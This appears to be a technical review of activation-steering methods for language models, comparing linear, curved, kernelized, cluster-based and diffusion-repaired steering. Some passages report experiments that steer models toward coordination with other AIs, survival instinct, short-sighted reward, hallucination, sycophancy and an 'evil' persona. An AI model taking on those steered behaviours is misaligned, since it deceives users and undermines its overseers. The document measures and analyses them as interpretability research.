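Adherence is weak evidence because the graph route runs through observed personas by construction, and adherence is measured with the same distance used to build the route. Coherence is more informative, but a persona that gave one stock answer to everything would score well on it. Rotation also avoids the loss of vector length in the middle of a straight line, but it did barely better than the straight line, so the shrinking vector is probably not the main problem.

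The best evidence is a human evaluation in which three psychology students rated 100 dialogues for naturalness on a five-point scale. The graph route averaged 3.82 and the straight line 3.41. The gap was larger for pairs with a long route (3.91 against 3.18) than for pairs with a nearly straight one (3.72 against 3.65). In one example, the model is steered halfway from the pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer and asked how the persona would respond to public criticism at work. On the straight line, it appreciates and rejects the criticism in the same answer. On the graph route, it calmly acknowledges the valid points and proposes a follow-up meeting to present evidence.

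This is the clearest case so far in which a path matters for free text and not only for a single next token, but it doesn't show that curvature is the reason. A route through the graph passes through other personas in the collection, so its midpoint is close to one the model can already play, perhaps a tactful manager. An experimenter could use that persona's vector directly, as with Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. A baseline that moves the straight line's midpoint to the nearest observed persona would show how much the route itself adds.

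### When a curved path should help

*PersonaManifold* sets a rule of using the graph route when the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance exceeds 1.2, which it does for about 60% of random pairs. This ratio mixes units, as the one from Raval and colleagues does, but for a different reason. It divides a length in local standard deviations by a distance in activation units. If personas lay on a flat sheet with a local variance of 0.25 in every direction, the ratio would be 2 for every pair, and with a variance of 4 it would be 0.5. The reported ratios cluster between 1.15 and 1.25 in all three models, which would be a coincidence unless the experimenters rescaled the activations in a way the formula omits.

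A route along links is also longer than a straight line even on flat data, because it zigzags between the available points. If each link points 34° away from the target on average, the route is 1.2 times as long as the straight line. Such detours are likely here because about 2,000 personas are spread thinly over an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. The experimenters checked their procedure on two-dimensional surfaces, a sphere and a rolled-up sheet, and found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with the true distances. These correlations don't show whether the ratio of route length to straight-line length is 1 on a flat surface.

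The ratio still predicts where linear steering will be less coherent. Linear steering had a coherence of 0.68 for Llama pairs in the lowest quarter of ratios and 0.58 for those in the highest, while the graph route scored 0.70 and 0.72. A high ratio may only mean that few personas lie between the pair, so that a straight line crosses empty space even if the space is flat. Whether the cause is curvature or a gap between personas doesn't matter for choosing a method. But the threshold of 1.2 comes from this procedure and this collection of personas, and there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

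### Attraction and repulsion

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, also use a kernel, but they need neither reduced coordinates nor an inverse. They score an activation $x$ by its average similarity to the activations $b_j$ that show the behaviour, minus its average similarity to the activations $a_i$ that don't:

$$\Pi(x) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j k(x, b_j) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i k(x, a_i), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

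Steering moves the activation a distance $\eta$ in the direction in which this score rises fastest,

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j k(x,b_j)(b_j - x) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i k(x,a_i)(a_i - x)\right].$$

Each example with the behaviour pulls the activation towards itself, each example without it pushes the activation away, and nearby examples have a stronger effect. If the kernel is the dot product $x\cdot y$, $g$ equals the difference of means.

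The advantage of a curved kernel is easiest to see when the target group has two parts. Suppose the examples with the behaviour lie at −1 and 1 on a line, those without it lie at 0, and $\sigma=1$. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the steering vector is zero. With the curved kernel, an activation at 0.2 still has $g = 0.19$ and moves towards 1, while one at −0.2 moves towards −1. Almost all of this movement comes from repulsion by the examples at 0, because the pulls of the two target points nearly cancel.

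The polynomial kernel has a simple form in this framework. With $p=2$ and a constant $c$ in place of $\gamma$, Abdullaev and colleagues derive

$$g = 2(M_B - M_A)\,x + 2c\,(\mu_B - \mu_A),$$

where $M_B$ and $M_A$ are the averages of $bb^\top$ and $aa^\top$. The direction is the usual steering vector plus a matrix times the activation, so it changes with the starting point in a regular way and can be nonzero even when the two means are equal.

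However, no kernel can recover "three days later" on the weekday circle. The starting days and the ending days are the same seven points, so the score is zero everywhere. Recovering the shift requires knowing which start belongs to which end, and the method, like Curveball, discards that pairing.

Two features limit how much of the method is really about curves. In most experiments it takes a single step, so each activation moves in a straight line, only in a direction of its own. And if all the similarities are about equal to some value $w$, the activation $x$ cancels and

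$$g \approx \frac{w}{\sigma^2}\,(\mu_B - \mu_A),$$

which is again the ordinary steering vector. Distances between points in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be similar, and Abdullaev and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance, which makes the typical similarity about 0.61. How far their method departs from plain addition therefore depends on how much the distances vary. The cosine between $g$ and the difference of means would measure the departure directly.

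The researchers tested six behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues' datasets in Gemma 2 9B, using 50 test questions per behaviour and a system prompt that discouraged it. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Addition | Curveball | Kernelized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | **40.2** |
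| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | **43.5** |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | **55.0** |
| Short-sighted reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | **58.5** |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.7 |

Kernelized steering beat addition by 9 to 11 points on three behaviours and by less than a point on a fourth. None of the methods shifted sycophancy or survival instinct. Curveball was slightly better than addition on two behaviours and much worse on two others, so its large lead over addition on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to a different model and different data.

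An ablation makes it harder to attribute the gains from kernelized steering to geometry. When Abdullaev and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with a rough approximation based on 64 sampled activations, corrigibility rose from 43.5% to 51.8%, while short-sighted reward fell from 58.5% to 55.3%. This increase in corrigibility was almost as large as the one from replacing addition with the exact kernel.

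### Baselines, tuning and fluency

| | Raval and colleagues | *PersonaManifold* | Abdullaev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | Difference of means, length one | Straight line between the same two personas | Difference of means |
| Choice of settings | Kernel by reconstruction error, then the best strength | Grid search on 200 held-out personas | Layer and strength on validation questions |
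| Check on the text | Trait score from a judge model | Similarity of answers, human ratings | Perplexity, in a separate refusal test |
| Work per token | Comparison with up to 2,000 stored activations, twice | One vector addition | Comparison with all reference activations |

The persona experiment best isolates the effect of the path because it is the only one that fixes both ends. In the other two experiments, the curved method also changes where each activation ends up and how far it moves. All three use baselines built from averages, and none includes a trained vector like those in Xu and colleagues' tests.

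Tuning may also have favoured the curved methods. The kernel search covered several kernel types, degrees and constants, while the fixed vector has only its strength to tune. This advantage is limited because Raval and colleagues chose the kernel by how well it reconstructed activations, not by how well it steered. *PersonaManifold* used the layer at which persona distances best predicted behaviour, which may not be the best layer for steering in a straight line.

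The methods differ most in their effect on fluency. Abdullaev and colleagues also tested the methods on how readily three chat models decline requests, accepting only settings that raised perplexity on ordinary prompts by at most 5% on validation data. Under this limit, their method changed behaviour more than addition did in two models and by the same amount in the third. Curveball had almost no effect in any of them. In two models it worked well only at strengths that exceeded the limit, and in the third no setting they tried worked.

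This suggests that some of Curveball's original gains came at strengths that damaged the text. However, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted Curveball's kernel PCA to 256 activations instead of the original 1,500 to 2,000, which they acknowledge may have put it at a disadvantage. They also applied the perplexity limit only to the refusal test. For the six behaviours in their table, they chose the settings that gave the matching answer the highest probability, so those gains could also have come at strengths that damaged the text.

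## Moving between clusters and within a cluster's own subspace

Most of the curved paths so far depend on there being a route from one natural activation to another through other natural activations. The activations may instead form many separate regions, each roughly flat and varying in only a few directions. The sub-clusters that Raval and colleagues found in their corrigibility data, each with its own best steering vector, would be consistent with this. Steering would then mean jumping between regions and making small shifts within them.

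### Regions with no path between them

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so a curve and a surface can't be parts of one connected manifold. Either a gap separates them, or they touch at a point that has no tangent space, because the number of available directions changes there. If they touch, a shortest path may still run through the data, but a spline with a fixed number of coordinates can't follow it. If a gap separates them, every path between them has to leave the data, so no geodesic through the data connects them.

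A density metric still gives a shortest path across a gap between clusters, because it assigns a finite length to steps in empty space. Suppose the gap is 10 wide and steps there keep their ordinary length. Every route across is then at least 10 long, and the shortest is a straight line. The curved method is therefore the same as linear steering on the part of the path where damage is expected under the off-manifold account.

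The evidence for such regions is mostly indirect. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) proposes that a language model's embeddings form a stratified space, a union of manifolds of different dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a smooth manifold only within small neighbourhoods of related meaning, which is enough to define a tangent space there. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Michael Robinson, Sourya Dey and Tony Chiang tested statistically whether token embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. According to *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), their tests rejected this hypothesis for GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, with $p < 3\times10^{-7}$, and some tokens had neighbourhoods with no well-defined dimension.

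These tests examine token embeddings, the fixed vectors that enter the first layer, not the middle-layer activations that people usually steer. Robinson and colleagues also stress that rejecting a smooth, regular structure doesn't reveal what structure the embeddings do have. It doesn't show that there are gaps, for example, since a space can be connected without being smooth. Measured dimension can also vary because a corpus samples the space unevenly, as *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (2024) points out. The paper adds that content words should have more spread-out neighbourhoods because more of them can fill the same slot in a sentence.

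### A mixture of flat patches

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, a paper at ICML, turn the picture into a model that they can fit to activations. A mixture of factor analyzers describes each activation $x$ as coming from one of $K$ regions:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \Psi)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid of region $k$. The few columns of $W_k$, called loadings, span the region's flat local subspace, which serves the same purpose as the tangent space in curved methods. The vector $z$ gives the activation's position in that subspace, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise in each entry.

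The mixture assigns an activation to regions by probability:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_k,\, W_kW_k^\top + \Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_j,\, W_jW_j^\top + \Psi)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from region $k$. This can differ from choosing the nearest centroid. Take activations with three entries, noise of variance 1 in each, and two equally common regions. Region A has its centroid at $(0,0,0)$ and one loading, $(3,0,0)$. Region B has its centroid at $(8,0,0)$ and one loading, $(0,3,0)$. The activation $(5,0,2)$ is closer to B's centroid (3.6 against 5.4), but the mixture assigns it to A with a probability of 96%, because A stretches in that direction and B doesn't.

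Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such mixtures on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with 10 loadings per region. Each was trained without labels on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large text collection. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose loadings separate historic registers, sports leagues and government bodies. Others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Gemma's regions were mostly narrow, while Llama's were mostly broad.

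A mixture can cover a connected, curved surface with flat patches, so the fit doesn't show that activations form separate regions. The patches seem to join up. When a judge model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. The fit also can't show that regions differ in dimension, because every region gets the same number of loadings.

The regions may not be very low-dimensional either. As a baseline, Shafran and colleagues replaced each held-out activation with its nearest K-means centroid, which gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. If the two methods' centroids are about equally good, ten loadings account for only a quarter to a third of the variation around the centroids. The rest is noise or structure that the loadings miss.

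### Jumping and shifting

The mixture suggests two interventions. One moves the activation towards a centroid, and the other shifts it along a region's loadings by chosen amounts $v$:

$$f_\mu(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu, \qquad f_W(x) = x + Wv$$

In the example above, moving $(5,0,2)$ halfway to B's centroid gives $(6.5,0,1)$, which the mixture assigns to B with 73% probability. Shifting $(5,0,2)$ along A's loading with $v=-1$ gives $(2,0,2)$. If the third entry represents something else about the prompt, moving toward B's centroid halves it, while shifting along A's loading doesn't change it.

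This loss is general. For any two activations $x$ and $y$,

$$f_\mu(x) - f_\mu(y) = (1-\alpha)(x-y),$$

so moving towards a centroid shrinks every difference between inputs by the same factor. Shafran and colleagues tried strengths from 0.15 to 0.80, which erase between 15% and 80% of what distinguishes one input from another. At $\alpha=1$ the intervention becomes the full replacement that Wurgaft and colleagues used on weekdays.

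The jump is also linear steering, because it moves the activation in a straight line toward the centroid without avoiding the space between regions. At moderate strengths, the activation may even stop in that space.

Shafran and colleagues support interpolation with a test on 100 regions of Gemma 2 2B, where interpolating scored 0.24 and adding the centroid as a vector scored 0.124. They conclude that a centroid encodes an absolute position. But a raw centroid includes whatever all activations have in common, so adding it pushes the activation in many irrelevant directions. The strengths used for addition, 0.4 to 100, also came from a test of other vectors. If the centroids were not rescaled, all but the two lowest strengths added more than a whole centroid. A fairer baseline would add the difference between the centroid and the average activation, at smaller strengths.

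### Countries in the centroids, positions in the subspaces

The localisation test measures whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries one variable. The experimenters train a mask that selects some of the method's components, intervene on only those components, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. In the RAVEL tasks, the variable is an entity's continent, language or country. In the MCQA task, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list.

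The table shows accuracy in per cent. A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. PCA uses the directions of greatest variation. DAS is a supervised search for the best subspace.

| Model | Task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
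| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted much smaller mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data. They reported the best combination of settings, which favours the mixture somewhat.

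In an ablation on Gemma, a mask that could select only centroids did as well as the full mixture on continent (86%), language (64%) and country (59%). On answer position, it scored 39%, compared with 80% for the full mixture. So the region an activation falls in is enough to identify the country, but the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies inside that region.

The opposite ablation replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and one subspace for all activations. It matched the mixture on the three RAVEL tasks, so these tasks don't show that separate regions are needed. On answer position it reached only 35% in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local structure, but the single analyzer had only as many loadings as one region of the mixture, which had up to 250 regions. PCA also uses one set of directions for every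 activation, and on answer position it came within 2.3 points of the mixture in Gemma and beat it by 3.8 in Llama. A global subspace seems to be enough if it has enough dimensions.

### The steering test used only centroids

Shafran and colleagues steered the two models towards 250 randomly chosen centroids per setting. At each of about 15 strengths, they generated eight continuations of the prompt "I think that", each up to 50 tokens long. GPT-4o mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, and kept the best strength for each centroid.

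On Gemma 2 2B, the centroids' median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features and difference-of-means vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B it was about a third higher than theirs, although layer 8 pulled the average down. Larger mixtures gave no consistent gain. ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction, and telling the model which concept to discuss both did better than the centroids.

The gain came from the concept score, while fluency was slightly lower on average. In Gemma, fluency was 0.84 to 0.90 with centroids and 0.97 to 1.00 with sparse autoencoder features. If moving to a centroid keeps activations closer to natural ones, it didn't make the text more fluent.

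A three-word prompt also hides the intervention's main drawback, which is that the activation loses half its own content. "I think that" contains almost nothing to erase, so the loss doesn't lower the score. AxBench, which supplied the scoring rubric, also scores how well a model follows instructions. That score would expose the loss, but this test left it out. Steering the model towards "film genres" on a prompt that asks for a recipe or a summary would show whether it still does what the user asked.

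The methods also had different targets, because Shafran and colleagues scored each centroid against a description of its own region and each sparse autoencoder feature against a description of that feature. Broad themes such as film genres are probably easier to express in 50 tokens than the narrower concepts that some features represent. Using both methods to steer towards the same list of concepts would remove this doubt about the comparison.

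The benchmark doesn't evaluate the other intervention, $x + Wv$. The evidence for it is a set of examples in which a centroid raises the probability of general words and a loading raises the probability of more specific ones. For example, the centroid of a superhero region promotes "Superman", "Batman" and "superhero", while one of its loadings promotes "Joker", "Gotham" and "Commissioner". These examples are suggestive, but Shafran and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence. An individual loading also has no fixed meaning, because any rotation of the loadings fits the data equally well.

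### A separate vector for each cluster

A less drastic way to use regions is to keep adding a steering vector but let the region determine which one. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately clusters activations with and without a behaviour at selected attention heads. It pairs each cluster without the behaviour with a cluster that has it, and derives one steering vector from each pair. For every token, it picks the vector that best matches the current activation. Across six models, this raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 9.9% on average over the best fixed vector.

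The pairing rule chooses the combination whose vectors are most nearly parallel. This works well for a concept whose direction changes little across activation space, but it would fail for one whose direction turns, such as "three days later" on the weekday circle.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, come closer to testing a local subspace. They steer models on four kinds of question about images: spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. For each example, they take the difference between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer. They divide the examples of each kind into five clusters, each represented by one real example, the medoid. For a new question, the method finds the three medoids with the most similar activations and adds a weighted sum of their steering vectors. It also finds the few directions along which the differences vary most within each cluster.

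The table shows accuracy in per cent on LLaVA-v1.5 7B. In the last column, a small classifier also selects weights for the local directions based on the kind of question.

| Question | Unsteered | One vector for all | Cluster vectors | Cluster vectors, weighted subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 59.6 | 56.2 | 79.0 | 87.7 |
| Count | 47.5 | 46.7 | 53.8 | 74.6 |
| Distance | 23.3 | 22.9 | 39.6 | 51.7 |
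| Depth | 73.3 | 73.1 | 99.6 | 90.4 |
| Average | 50.9 | 49.7 | 68.0 | 76.1 |

In Qwen2-VL 7B, which starts from 77.4% on average, the cluster vectors reached 80.8% and the weighted version 82.3%.

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, most of the first gain came from choosing among clusters. The local subspaces helped only once the method weighted their directions differently for each kind of question, and this weighting worsened results on depth questions because the classifier often mistook them for distance questions. The ablation is still the best evidence here that steering inside a cluster's subspace is useful. However, these subspaces contain differences between right and wrong answers, while Shafran and colleagues' subspaces contain the variation in the activations themselves.

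Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of a single vector to conflict between clusters. The five medoid vectors for distance questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03. But each of those vectors comes from a single example, so noise could also explain the low similarity. If every example's difference consists of one shared vector of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 5, two of them have a cosine of about $1/26 = 0.04$ without any conflict. Comparing the clusters' average vectors would separate the two explanations. It is also unclear what the vectors contain. When Chen and colleagues built them from contrasting instructions instead of correct and incorrect answers, the benefit disappeared.

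### Flat outputs, sudden jumps

So far, a region has meant a place where activations are common, but regions can also be defined by how the later layers respond. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation after the first layer with points on a straight line between the activations for two prompts. They then measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

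As the activation moved from that of "The house at the end of the street was very" to that of the same words ending in "in", the model's output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then stayed almost flat. Between two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

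Janiak and colleagues measured activations before the conversion to probabilities, where a linear map would give a steady change. A linear map followed by that conversion, the simple explanation for the weekday jumps at layer 28, therefore can't explain their results. The layers between the intervention and the measurement must resist small changes and amplify larger ones.

One proposed reason is error correction. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts interfere with each other, and later layers should suppress the interference while letting real concepts through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations at layer 2 in various directions and recording, for each direction, the angle at which the activation near the end of the model began to change substantially.

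If the model responded only to the size of a push, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions would need the same angle as either one alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise the departure from this with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if nothing is special about the two directions. For difference-of-means directions such as gender or wealth, $p$ was about 2.3 across six models, while random directions and directions of greatest variation gave about 2. From their formula, an equal mixture then needs a push larger by a factor of

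$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p} = 2^{\,0.065} \approx 1.05.$$

So the model does treat concept directions as special, but the difference is only about 5%.

### Basins between activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) map these regions along circles in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They take an activation and a direction at right angles to it, and follow the same kind of great circle that rotation methods use. Passing every point of the circle through a few layers gives a new curve $\eta(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the starting activation, and they measure the curve's speed $\|\dot\eta(\theta)\|$. They call a stretch where the speed is low a basin, because the layers squeeze nearby activations together there. Where the speed is high, the layers pull activations apart, which makes a barrier. The speed is the length of a step under a pullback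 metric, but one that measures the change in activations a few layers later instead of the change in next-token probabilities.

On circles through two natural activations, each activation lay in its own basin, with a barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones mostly shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. A single Gaussian therefore describes natural activations poorly, which supports the idea of many regions. For many of these tests, the researchers removed the preceding text to isolate the feed-forward blocks.

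Low speed over a few layers shows only that nearby activations become relatively closer, not that they converge to the same point. Finlayson and colleagues call their work largely exploratory and expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Activations could therefore fall into separate basins at a larger scale and lie on curved surfaces at a smaller one.

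On this view, steering works by moving an activation over a barrier into another basin. It fails when the push stops short of the next basin or overshoots it. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek articles fell into a separate basin for each language, and the English basin was the largest.

### Choosing the strength for each token

This account suggests a rule for choosing the steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues used the difference between the English and Chinese centroids at layer 16 as their steering vector. For each English token, they searched along the steering direction for other basins and chose the strength that moved the activation to the lowest point of the deepest one, up to a maximum. If the only other basin was in the opposite direction, they didn't steer, since the model was probably producing Chinese already. If there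 was no other basin in either direction, which happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens, they used a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 other activations.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the most likely next token was in the wrong script or in Chinese. Punctuation and other neutral tokens count as neither. The Wikipedia and web tests each had 10,000 tokens, and the tuning used Wikipedia. For the "best possible" row, each token's strength was chosen with knowledge of the result.

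| Strength | Wrong script, Wikipedia | Wrong script, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full centroid difference | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Tuned, same for all tokens | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Lands in a basin | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best possible | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The paper's headline figures, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on web text. On Wikipedia, the changes are 6% and 1.5%. By the wrong-script measure, the rule closes 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. Both gains are statistically significant. The larger one is on web text, where the tuned strength has to generalise to new text, as one would hope from a rule that adapts to each token.

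The method steers in the same straight line as before and changes only the distance, so its success supports adapting the strength, not following a path that fits the data. Other rules that adapt the strength, such as the gate in Spherical Steering, might capture part of the same gain, but the comparison includes only fixed strengths.

Script is also an easy target, because any Chinese character counts as a success, even one that doesn't fit the sentence. At some tokens, no steering strength along this direction makes the model switch to Chinese script. According to Finlayson and colleagues, these are mainly unfinished English words, which the model still completes in English.

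## Correcting a steered activation with a generative model of activations

An experimenter can steer in a straight line and then correct the resulting activation, instead of choosing a better path or strength. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called a Generative Latent Prior, on one billion natural activations and use it to move steered activations back towards natural ones. The network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. Many image generators use the same kind of network.

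### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with a natural activation $z_0$, rescaled so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. The experimenters mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The network sees only $z_t$ and $t$, and it learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - z_0$. Many combinations of activation and noise could have produced the same $z_t$, so the best prediction is an average over them, weighted by how common each activation is. To remove noise, the experimenters repeat a small step from $t$ to a lower value $t'$:

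$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,\hat u(z_t, t),$$

where $\hat u$ is the network's prediction. If they start from pure noise at $t=1$ and continue to $t=0$, they get a new artificial activation.

The activations come from the middle layer of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, run on web text. The network processes each token's activation separately, without attention, and takes neither the prompt nor the concept as input.

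### How natural the samples are

Luo and colleagues compare artificial and real activations by Fréchet distance. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, its square is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Two finite samples of real activations also differ a little, which sets a floor.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
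|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Samples from the largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder's reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The autoencoder had the easier task, since it started from real activations and the diffusion model started from noise. Even so, the researchers' description of their samples as "near-indistinguishable" is too strong for the larger Llama, where the diffusion model's distance is more than twice the floor and not far below the autoencoder's.

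Fréchet distance also compares only the mean and covariance. A single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score perfectly, yet Finlayson and colleagues could tell such artificial activations from natural ones almost every time by the barriers between them. Applying their barrier test to the diffusion model's samples would show whether the model has learned separate regions or curves.

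The effect on the language model is more informative. The researchers took real activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, mixed them half and half with noise, denoised them with the diffusion model and put them back at every ordinary token of 2,048 web texts. Llama's loss on the next token rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 5% and 22% respectively. The diffusion model was trained only on activations from the base version of Llama, but it also worked on the instruction-tuned version, where the loss rose by 0.086, compared with 0.222 for the autoencoder.

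These figures also measure how much the correction itself harms the model. None of the activations had been steered, but denoising them still made the model slightly worse.

### Steer, add noise, denoise

To repair a steered activation, the researchers borrow a method for making edited images look realistic:

1. They add the steering vector as usual, $h + \alpha v$, and rescale the result as in training.
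2. They mix it with noise at $t = 0.5$.
3. They denoise it from $t=0.5$ to $t=0$ in 20 steps and undo the rescaling.

The starting value of $t$ sets how much the network may change the steered activation. At 0 the activation stays as it is, and at 1 nothing of it remains.

A simple case shows what the repair keeps. Suppose the natural activations form one bell-shaped cloud around zero, with standard deviation $s$ in some direction. For a perfect denoiser that takes very small steps, the share of a push in that direction that survives, on average, is

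$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}}.$$

| Natural spread $s$ in the direction of the push | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At the setting of 0.5, denoising keeps almost all of the steering if the steering vector points in a direction where natural activations vary a lot, but removes almost all of it if they hardly vary in that direction.

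The same shares apply to the rest of the activation. In directions where activations vary little, the repair discards most of what the activation encoded about the prompt and replaces it with a random draw. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest giving the network the clean activation as an extra input.

### Concept against fluency

Correcting a steered activation may weaken the steering, so the researchers varied the steering strength and compared the methods' concept scores at each level of fluency. They tested three kinds of steering, using language models or trained classifiers to judge the concept.

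For sentiment, they steered with a difference of means and had the model continue neutral openings. The repair improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment in the larger Llama, tested on 1,000 openings. In one pair of equally fluent continuations of "as a young child," the unrepaired text repeated that the narrator was a very good student, while the repaired text, steered a third more strongly, was about the narrator always having been fascinated by a story.

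They also steered with 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, each with a written description, and the repair again improved the trade-off. Such steering can fail because the feature's direction doesn't match its description or because steering pushes the activation off the manifold. They infer that the second cause explains some of the failures.

The third test used vectors for three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in the instruction-tuned Llama, with 200 answers per trait. With repair, the model scored higher on all three traits at the same fluency. For the evil persona, steering at strength 2 without repair and at strength 3 with repair both gave a fluency of 34 out of 100.

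The method's gains are largest when the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation, where text is often poor with or without repair. The scores also don't measure whether the model still does what the user asked. When steered with a feature for proper nouns and dates, the unrepaired model responded to a cubic equation with a list of multiple-choice options, while the repaired one wrote about someone who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983. The repaired response fits the feature better, but neither solves the equation.

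### Scaling and cost

On the smaller Llama, the researchers trained diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. The training loss followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Each 60-fold increase in $C$ halves the distance to the estimated floor of 0.52. Sentiment steering improved as the loss fell, with the steering vectors unchanged. This supports the off-manifold account, because the only thing that improved was the model of natural activations. But a better denoiser also loses less of the original activation, so part of the improvement may simply be that the repair does less harm.

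For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, repairing the activations takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as running the language model, because the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times for each token.

### What the repair says about steering failures

This correction tests the off-manifold account more directly than any curved path does, because the steering vector and the layer stay the same. If the problem is instead overlap between features, we wouldn't expect the correction to help much, since an activation that expresses an unwanted second trait can still be natural.

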